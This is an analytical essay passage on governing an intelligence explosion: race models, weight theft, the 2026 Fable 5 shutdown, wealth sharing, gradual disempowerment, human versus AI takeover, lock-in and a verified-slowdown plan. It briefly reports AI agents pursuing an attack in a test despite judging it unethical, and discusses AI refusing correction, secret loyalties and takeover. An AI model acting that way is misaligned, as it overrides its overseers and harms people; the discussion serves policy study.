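A disaster here means an intelligence explosion that nobody controls. Every team in the model wants to control the result, but competition between them makes it less likely that any of them will. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar point about states, which might accept a high risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

In the model, an attack that slows the leader without stopping it makes disaster more likely because it reduces the leader's lead, Δ. With enmity of 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. An attack that delayed both sides equally would not have this effect and might give researchers more time to work on alignment.

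The model is simple, and its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that there is one winner, and that teams can't make agreements or stop each other. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 suggest that real developers don't always take as much risk as competition seems to require. If states could enforce an agreement, knowing each other's capabilities might make them safer, because they could see whether anyone was cheating.

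### Stealing the leader's models

A state that is behind could also copy the leader's AI by stealing its weights, the files that hold the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Advances take months to spread peacefully, but a successful theft could eliminate a lead in software almost at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2025 that security staff at AI companies assumed China had probably already penetrated their employers and could take what it really wanted. He thought the companies avoided stronger security because it would slow them down. Wildeford and Delaney also think China could very likely steal a model if it tried. These are informed opinions about security in 2025, and they don't show that anyone has stolen a leading model.

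How long stolen software helps a rival depends on when the theft happens and how many chips the rival has. In the worked example, if a rival with a fifth as many chips steals the leader's software after the fifth doubling, it can run a fifth as many automated researchers. With λ at 1.40, it then progresses about 10% as fast as the leader (0.2^1.4). Its next doubling takes about 11 months, while the leader completes four more in about three months. The rival would have to keep stealing to keep up. But if it stole the software after progress had levelled off, its copy would stay nearly as good as the leader's, and the leader's remaining advantage would be in chips and factories.

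A reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article describes stealing a rival's AI system as a form of maiming, because it reduces the gap between states. Theft is also less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But in the race model a smaller gap means less safety, and if theft made two teams exactly equal, neither could take any precautions without falling behind. The thief also would not have set the stolen system's goals. If the system were misaligned or secretly loyal to its original owner, the thief might not find out until after coming to depend on it.

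### Washington and its own companies

A government can give orders to an AI company in its own country, while a foreign government has to break in. The US government gave Anthropic orders in June 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that asked for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release and ruled out any licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners.

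On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

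The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. According to DW, the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances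 change.

OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order. It had shared the partners' names with the government. RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration approved a broad release.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, reaches much the same conclusion. The administration finished the framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which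 models the framework covered or who had access to it.

Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorised. Export controls have a basis in law, but the Atlantic Council considers them a poor fit because they normally restrict particular uses rather than a whole service. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate even if the government's legal authority is uncertain.

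### Would the state take control first?

The June order is good evidence that the American government can force a company to withdraw a model within hours, and that at least one company will obey even when it thinks the government is wrong. This counts against the idea that a company could openly use superintelligence to overpower its own government, because the government would probably intervene long before then if it saw what was happening.

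But this was an easy case. Fable 5 was on public sale, so Amazon's researchers could test it, and the government acted three days after its release. Nobody outside the company could have reported a similar problem with a model Anthropic used only internally. The order also left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models for research, so a similar ban would barely slow an intelligence explosion inside the company.

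The power to block Fable 5 let the government decide who used it, but gave the government no say over the goals Anthropic trained into the model and no ability to build a successor. Anthropic has since moved the government somewhat closer to directing models by committing to provide early access to those that advance capabilities important for national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Officials who used this access well might notice an intelligence explosion early, but they would still depend on the company to give them the right model and explain what it could do.

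The two sides also took 18 days to settle a dispute about a single way to bypass one model's safeguards. That would be too slow near the peak of an intelligence explosion. A government that wanted control at that point would have to halt the research first and negotiate afterwards, and it might hesitate if it believed China was close behind. RANE already warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

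The state could take control before a company used its AI against others, but only if officials knew about the company's internal systems, had authority over research as well as releases, and acted early. A takeover would stop the company's chief executive from using an intelligence explosion to rule the country, but it could give a president the same opportunity, because at present most of the power would go to the president and a few appointees. Conner points out that, under secret rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election and refuse the other.

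## Who would gain and who would lose under human control

Whether a company's founders or a president directed the most capable AI, everyone else would care about how much of the new wealth reached them and whether they had any say in what happened next. People could gain a lot of wealth without any say, or the reverse.

Suppose world output grows a thousandfold and the controllers give away 1% of it. Everyone else receives ten times what the whole world produces today, so the average person becomes about ten times as rich. The controllers keep the other 99%, along with the AI, the factories and the weapons. If they later cut the gift to 0.01%, everyone else has to live on a tenth of today's world output. A strike would achieve nothing because the controllers don't need workers, and nobody could outvote or overpower them.

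Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, somebody else has illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation takes away their ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement takes away their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales uses the last term for humanity as a whole losing that influence to AI, so rule by a single human wouldn't count, but it would leave almost every individual with just as little influence. The people living on the 1% have escaped incapacitation for now, but nothing protects them from the other two.

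### What each group's gain depends on

The controllers would gain the most wealth and influence, provided they really are in control. If Aguirre is right that a superintelligence would absorb its owners' power, they would lose along with everyone else. Each controller's position would also depend on the others, since six members of a ruling committee of ten could decide to exclude the other four.

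Shareholders' claim on profits is worth something only while the controllers honour it or a court can make them. Owning a lot of capital may not preserve influence when the economy changes quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

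Citizens of the leading country can vote for a government that taxes or regulates the AI companies based there. Their gain depends on whether officials still obey election results once AI can run the country without voters' cooperation.

Workers could still earn a lot from a small share of an enormous economy. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century. If that share fell to 1% while output grew a thousandfold, total wages would be about 17 times what they are now. If the share fell to zero, workers would have to live on savings, gifts or government payments. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers might therefore feel richest, and be least willing to fight politically, shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

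People in other countries can't vote in the leading country's elections and wouldn't receive any national dividend it paid. Their share would depend on what their countries could offer or withhold, such as minerals, chip-making machines, or their own AI that is only a few months behind. A poor country with none of these would depend on the leading country's generosity.

Future people can't vote, strike or sue, so what they gain depends on whether they inherit arrangements they can still change, and on how the living use the new wealth.

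### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise, long before any of them is likely to earn extremely large profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The obligation works like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

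In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of about $2.4 trillion and 20% of about $2.3 trillion, or $488 billion in total. That is a tenth of its profit. The same schedule gives these results for other companies:

| Profit, as a share of world output | Donation, as a share of profit | What the company keeps, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
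| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 18% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 44% | 28% |

The company in the last row gives away more than a fifth of world output and keeps more than a quarter under a single management. That would make it about as large, relative to the world, as the American economy is now. In this case, the Windfall Clause would make other people rich without giving them any control over the company.

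The promise has a low expected cost if companies make it early. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost today is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the company instead had a 50% chance of owing the same annual amount starting in five years, the expected cost would be about $1.5 trillion. Their argument that American company law permits the promise also relies on its low expected cost, because courts judge such decisions by what managers knew at the time. As an intelligence explosion became more likely, companies would have less reason to sign and a weaker legal case for doing so.

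O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but their clause needs only willing companies, not a political majority, and the money can cross borders. The clause might also make a race safer. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team takes fewer risks if it would gain more from a rival's safe victory, as it would with a share of the winner's profits. Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would instead make a race more dangerous, because the donations would mainly benefit the winning company's managers and give them another reason to hurry. Both effects could occur, and which is larger probably depends on who decides where the money goes.

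### Citizens' dividends

A government could instead take a stake in AI companies and pay its citizens from the returns. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of it a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. If the fund grew a thousandfold along with output, the payment would be over $1 million.

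The bill also tries to give the public a say. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, the Senate would confirm them, and they would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. But half the stock might not be enough. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust could still outvote the commission unless the law also overrode their special rights. If the commission could outvote them, its seven members would have a great deal of power over AI.

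OpenAI has proposed a milder version, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth by investing in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also warns in its proposal that the gains could concentrate in a few "firms like OpenAI". Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls such ideas "early and exploratory". In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may have their own reasons to want the public as a part-owner, since it could protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit.

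Supporters of sharing also appeal to fairness. Sanders argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, and *Democratising AI* (2023) makes a similar point about the centuries of human work in the training data. That argument supports paying people everywhere, because American companies didn't train their models only on American writing. Both funds, however, would pay only the citizens or residents of one country.

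### Whether anyone could hold the controllers to a promise

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find ways round the Windfall Clause. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, explains why breaking the clause could be cheaper than keeping it. A company that broke it would pay only if it lost in court, and then probably no more than it already owed plus legal fees.

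The court might also award much less. English judges don't compensate people for losing something that was only a "remote speculation", and a claim that a company will soon earn over 1% of world output could seem that speculative until the company does so. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer who knew nothing of the promise, and a court would not undo the sale.

The law student suggests that the parties appoint experts in advance to assess the damages, or that the company promise a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to order it to hand over. Issuing the shares at the start would be safer still, because the recipients would already own their part of the profits and would not have to sue for it. But even ownership depends on a state that can enforce it, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the state.

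OpenAI has already replaced one promise of this kind. It originally capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit. In October 2025 it switched to ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), explains in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit got a stake worth about $130 billion and will get more if the company reaches a certain valuation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the non-profit gave up far more than it received.

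Whether the change helped the non-profit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the cap would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total, and ignore the possible extra shares. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap but now gets $260 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI pays out $100 trillion, the non-profit would have received $99 trillion but now gets $26 trillion. The change therefore helps the non-profit in ordinary futures and costs it most after an intelligence explosion, the case the cap suited best. OpenAI could make this change without breaking a contract. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and the non-profit, which controlled the company, agreed to it.

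### Would the controllers themselves gain?

Economists often assume that each tenfold increase in wealth adds about the same amount to a person's satisfaction. If so, rich people have surprisingly little to gain from taking everything. Suppose an executive would become 100 times richer if control were broadly shared, and 100,000 times richer by seizing it. If each tenfold increase adds one unit of satisfaction, shared control would add two units and a successful seizure would add five. If a failed attempt, ending in prison or death, is as bad as losing three units, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%.

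That is a high bar for a coup, but an overconfident executive could easily believe they had met it. The calculation also leaves out motives other than money. Someone who enjoys ruling, or expects a rival to seize control first, would accept worse odds.

Controllers are more likely to share their wealth than their power. Under the same assumption, a controller who gives away half of an enormous fortune loses less than a third of a step, so even slight goodwill towards other people could be enough to make them rich. Power is harder to give away in small pieces. A controller who lets other people overrule a decision loses that decision altogether, and those people might use their new power to take the rest.

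### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose out even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its users asked. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and rulers need officials and soldiers. An ideology can't spread if it destroys the communities that believe in it.

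AI that replaces people would remove this dependence, and competition would push everyone to adopt it. A company whose managers insist on understanding each investment would lose business to one that lets AI decide. Countries would be under similar pressure. If two economies started out the same size, and one grew by 30% a year because AI made the decisions while the other grew by 20% because people still reviewed them, the first would be more than twice as large after ten years and about five times as large after twenty. Even if every AI system obeyed perfectly, the people giving the orders would have less and less freedom to order anything that slowed growth.

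In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but their share of the economy shrinks. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is booming.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving one problem can make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a dividend, people get an income but depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. The dividend could therefore protect their wealth while weakening the influence they would need to defend it.

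A state can go on serving people whose labour it doesn't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Norway's government has large oil revenues and remains democratic. These cases are only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. They suggest that it matters whether people secure their rights before or after the new wealth arrives.

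People with obedient AI might also see the problem coming and use the AI to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests. But seeing the problem doesn't let any one competitor leave the race, and the researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument about gradual disempowerment also depends on competition. A government or company that dominated the world could slow everything down without losing to anyone, so gradual disempowerment is mainly a danger when many groups hold comparable AI, which is one form that broadly shared control could take. Sharing control more widely makes a human takeover less likely, but it also leaves more competitors who would have to agree on any limits.

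### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, whereas most people who worry about AI takeover assume that even bad human rule would be better. He calls his essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, and several of its premises are open to dispute.

Davidson first compares the average values of humans and AI systems. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than anyone can watch a child, and they work hard to reward it for honesty and kindness. Davidson finds current models nicer and more patient than most people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a random human would.

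The main reason for doubt, which he also gives, is that future models may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success and very little from lessons in being kind. This has become more worrying since he wrote, because OpenAI's agents went ahead with the Hugging Face attack although they recognised that it was unethical. Their behaviour during a test doesn't show what they would do with real power, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training reliably produces better morals than people have.

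Average values matter less than they seem to, because an average person would not take over the world. Davidson thinks whoever did would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. If one person in 100 is like this, and such people are 50 times as likely as others to seize power when they can, they would make up about a third of those who did. A human ruler might also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely of an AI. But some ruthless people behave badly to get ahead, and might treat others better once they had nothing left to gain.

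The same reasoning applies to AI. If an AI system takes over, its developers' attempts to align it have failed, which is a reason to expect its values to be worse. Davidson thinks it is only a moderate reason, because developers try to teach an AI both to care about good things and to accept correction, and a takeover is mainly evidence that the second lesson failed. The AI might still want much of what people want but refuse to let them interfere. He adds that an AI that managed to take over would be very competent and so less likely to make a disastrous mistake, although a human ruler who took an AI's advice would have the same advantage.

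Many online replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* concern how hard alignment is. One participant thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If it is hard, an AI's good behaviour in training would reveal little about its goals. Another participant points out that training has often produced goals quite different from those the developers intended.

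Whether an AI takeover would be better than human rule depends on how likely the AI is to have good goals. Suppose that a typical human ruler would achieve 30% of what the future could be worth, an AI with recognisably good goals would achieve 50%, and an AI with alien goals would achieve nothing. The AI takeover is then better only if the AI has more than a 60% chance of having good goals. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the human ruler creates a world worth minus 50%, the threshold falls to 44%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone who thinks that a rebellious AI would probably have alien goals should prefer the human ruler.

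Humans also have more in common with one another than with an unknown system. One participant argues that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people, such as love, admiration or obedience. A human ruler would therefore want other humans to exist, while an AI might have no use for them. Another replies that a ruler can get obedience through fear, and might come to prefer AI companions that are funnier and more attractive than any human. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a ruler who didn't need it would act.

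Perhaps the best reason to prefer a human takeover is that it could be reversed, a point that several of the replies raise but Davidson does not discuss. A ruler can die, change their mind or lose power to someone better, so things can improve as long as people exist, but not if an AI kills everyone. However, advanced medicine might keep a ruler alive indefinitely, and AI guards might make assassination or revolt impossible. The two kinds of takeover could also merge, since a ruler who relies on AI reports for information and acts through AI systems might eventually decide very little.

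Alignment would make a human takeover easier, but it would also make broadly shared control possible. Davidson's argument is only about takeovers, so the comparison doesn't settle whether people should try to solve alignment.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means an arrangement is so secure that nobody can change it. It has been rare, because rulers die, their successors disagree, soldiers change sides and other countries interfere. AI could weaken all these causes of change. A ruler could train AI systems to enforce a set of rules, copy them so that no accident could destroy them all, and have them check one another for drift from the original instructions. Such systems don't age, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

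A dictatorship with a 2% chance of ending in any given year lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.01%, the average would rise to 10,000 years, and a regime that spread into space before it ended could affect far more people than have ever lived. A small difference in the character of the first people in control could then matter more than anything they did for people alive at the time.

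Permanently locking in the values of those in control would be harmful even if they were kind. People in earlier centuries accepted slavery and the subjection of women, and later generations could reject both because nobody had made them permanent. People who controlled an intelligence explosion today would probably be wrong about something comparable. If they fixed their values in AI systems that outlasted them, future people might be wealthy and well treated but unable to correct the mistake.

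A democratic majority could do this too, for example by permanently dividing up the solar system by treaty. Some forms of permanence seem desirable, such as a rule that nobody may ever seize absolute power. Such a rule keeps other decisions open, but someone has to enforce it. Enforcers who could never be replaced would hold the kind of power the rule forbids.

Lock-in also weakens the case for preferring a human takeover. If a ruler's regime could last for thousands of years, the chance that later generations will improve it is worth much less, though it is still better than extinction, which leaves no chance of improvement.

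## Who should hold the capability: the main proposals

The first people to control a superintelligence might keep that control for good, so others need to influence who those people are before an intelligence explosion begins. A single national project, several competing companies under regulation, or an international project could hold the capability. Governments could also slow or ban its development so that nobody holds it yet.

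The table gives rough answers to four questions about each proposal. Does it lower the risk that people lose control of AI? Does it stop a few people from gaining lasting power? Could anyone enforce it? If it causes delay, how much benefit would be lost, and how much would rivals gain?

| Proposal | Losing control | Lasting power for a few | Enforcement | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad | Greatest danger | Easy against outsiders, hard against the project's leaders | Small, unless the project pauses |
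| Several regulated companies | Depends on whether regulators can keep up | Less danger while the companies stay close | Possible under one country's laws | Moderate, since foreign rivals may catch up |
| International project | Less racing if all major powers join | Depends on who has a vote and a veto | Needs inspections in many countries | Long negotiations before it starts |
| Verified slowdown | Lower risk while it lasts, perhaps higher if it collapses | Less danger if several countries reach the same level | Needs inspections and a believable threat | About ten years without superintelligence |
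| Ban | Lowest risk while it lasts | Little danger until somebody ends the ban | Hardest to keep up for decades | Largest loss of benefits |

### One national project

The American government could merge the leading companies' chips, staff and models into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) compares this with keeping several projects. AGI here means AI about as capable as people at most work.

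The case for merging American AI projects into one is that the companies would stop racing one another. With all their chips, the merged project might also build a longer lead over China and use it to pause before developing superintelligence. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them.

Each advantage could shrink or disappear. China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

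The effect on power is clearer. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty in a competitor's model, and they have to sell good AI to the public to stay in business. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would work more closely with the president. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting such a project to basic training and safety tests, while private companies adapt and sell its models. But the two researchers have seen no plan that would reliably hold the project to these limits once it was powerful.

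They are very unsure whether merging would be good, but their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on their view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose merging raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship by ten percentage points. If it also cut the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 25%, it would be worthwhile only if the dictatorship were less than half as bad as the takeover. If it cut that chance only from 5% to 4%, the dictatorship would have to be less than a tenth as bad.

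Some people support a merger because they think it will happen anyway and want to design it well. Forethought doubts a merger is inevitable. Training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government also doesn't need to own a project to control it, as it showed in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

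*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any merged project keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and stay able to abandon rapid development if it isn't. These are good precautions against losing control of AI, but they do less to limit the power of the project's leaders, because the leaders who received the warnings would be the ones who needed restraining.

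### Several companies under regulation

Regulators could keep several companies in the race but limit how far ahead any of them gets. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better software as well as more chips. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain (a little over three doublings) takes about 11 months at the start and less than two and a half months at the end, so the rule would allow a shorter and shorter lead as progress sped up. But regulators would have to know about the company's best internal model, which a cheating company would hide.

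Daniel Kokotajlo prefers a simpler rule. He told 80,000 Hours that leading companies now use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, and that a government could limit this to 20%, with the rest serving customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. Officials could check compliance without understanding the research, and customers would get cheaper AI.

Kokotajlo thinks China would catch up only a little if the US slowed down, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American work and would slow down too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect. In its example, which uses assumed rather than measured figures, a country that is six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

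In the same model, some rules that make the leader safer increase the risk to the world. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the explosion, so the follower can catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid much of this problem, which is a reason to start early with something like Kokotajlo's limit.

Regulation could itself concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written law could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Regulators would need to be independent of both the president and the companies. Otherwise, this proposal could turn into a national project without a vote.

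### An international project and the Baruch Plan

Governments could instead build advanced AI together and forbid everyone else from building it. I. J. Good's suggestion of a machine under United Nations control was an early version of this proposal. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

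Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but Soviet opposition then blocked it.

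An AI project would face the same dispute about who gives up an advantage first. If the United States kept its lead until inspections worked, China would have to open its data centres to a country that was still ahead. If the United States shared its models first, it could not take them back. Model weights are harder to recover than bombs because a government that left the project could keep a copy.

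Chips are easier to control because only a few factories make advanced ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware there. So verifying compliance is probably a smaller obstacle than agreeing on who decides.

The voting rules would also determine how well the project protected people from a takeover. Under majority voting, a majority of the governments could exclude the rest and keep the superintelligence for themselves. If decisions had to be unanimous, any government could block action in an emergency. An international project would reduce racing, but it would still put the most capable AI in one place, where a small group might capture it.

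### Plan A: a verified slowdown

The most detailed plan for avoiding both a race and a monopoly is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the team behind *AI 2027* published in July 2026. The team calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo explained its four principles to 80,000 Hours:

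- **Buy time.** Governments forbid intelligence explosions, and AI improves at something like the pace of recent decades.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish their training methods and the activity in their training data centres. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should share "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
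- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

Under one proposal, each country would regulate its own AI companies, watch what other countries did, and bargain with them over anything that seemed dangerous. There would be no global regulator. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then stop improving while vast numbers of these systems worked on alignment. If they didn't solve it, the pause could continue.

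The economy would roughly double every year during the delay, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, with the rest living on a citizens' dividend. So by ordinary standards people would lose little from the delay, although they would wait longer for anything that only a superintelligence could invent.

#### How the two sides would check each other

*Introducing Plan A*, by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, describes the inspections. Auditors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them and use sales records to trace old ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would move its chips to registered data centres that the other could inspect.

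Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost under $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. An emergency programme would need 6 to 18 months to build the equipment. Until then, inspectors could check by hand that the machines were switched off and cold.

Alexander reports that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a project with 1.5% of the chips would work about an eighth as fast, and 18 months of progress would take it about 12 years. It could go faster by copying research that others published. Kokotajlo adds that if such a small project could succeed in two years, the large ones could do it in a few months today, which would make the present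 race even more dangerous than he thinks.

#### What happens if the deal collapses

During the pause, countries would keep adding chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to stacking dry wood inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. Computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root assumption, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, still far too fast for any committee to respond.

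This is why Plan A needs the power to destroy computers. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland.

Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace them, which by then would make up most of both economies. China would also fall further behind, because in the scenario it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the older chips that would survive.

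Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, so that nobody uses the threat in an ordinary trade dispute. He accepts that if one country started an intelligence explosion that looked probably safe, the others might not stop it. That is a serious gap, because a misaligned system might look that way too. He still considers the result better than today's race, since the others would at least have had years to examine the evidence.

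Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that were already making money. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and suspects that new designs are more likely than larger versions of old ones to break alignment methods.

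Gan tests how long a pause could last if the only answer to cheating were to restart one's own research. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to cooperate for about 19 months. After that, growing computing power leaves too little time to respond to a secret advance. Joint safety research extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, but Plan A's pause lasts five years. The exact numbers depend on invented payoffs, but the general pattern is probably right, so Plan A depends heavily on the threat that Davidson doubts.

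#### Would they sign it, and who would gain?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When a Chinese company in the scenario discovers a risky way for AI to learn on the job, the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree. Governments might not put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. A member of the Plan A team answered that anyone is welcome to propose a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than no arrangement.

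In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Davidson adds that if the deal collapsed, these gains could help China dominate. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation, because a government that had already restricted its own companies would be more convincing when it asked China to do the same.

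Plan A would make a takeover by one company much harder, since rivals would have similar AI and anyone could check the published training records for secret loyalties. It would protect people less from governments acting together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the monitoring equipment could let officials read most of what people do with AI. In one of the team's role-playing exercises, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. About ten of the team's roughly 100 exercises began with an agreement in principle on something like Plan A. These went better on average, but this is weak evidence because there were so few and the plan's supporters ran them.

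The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even then, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, most likely because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

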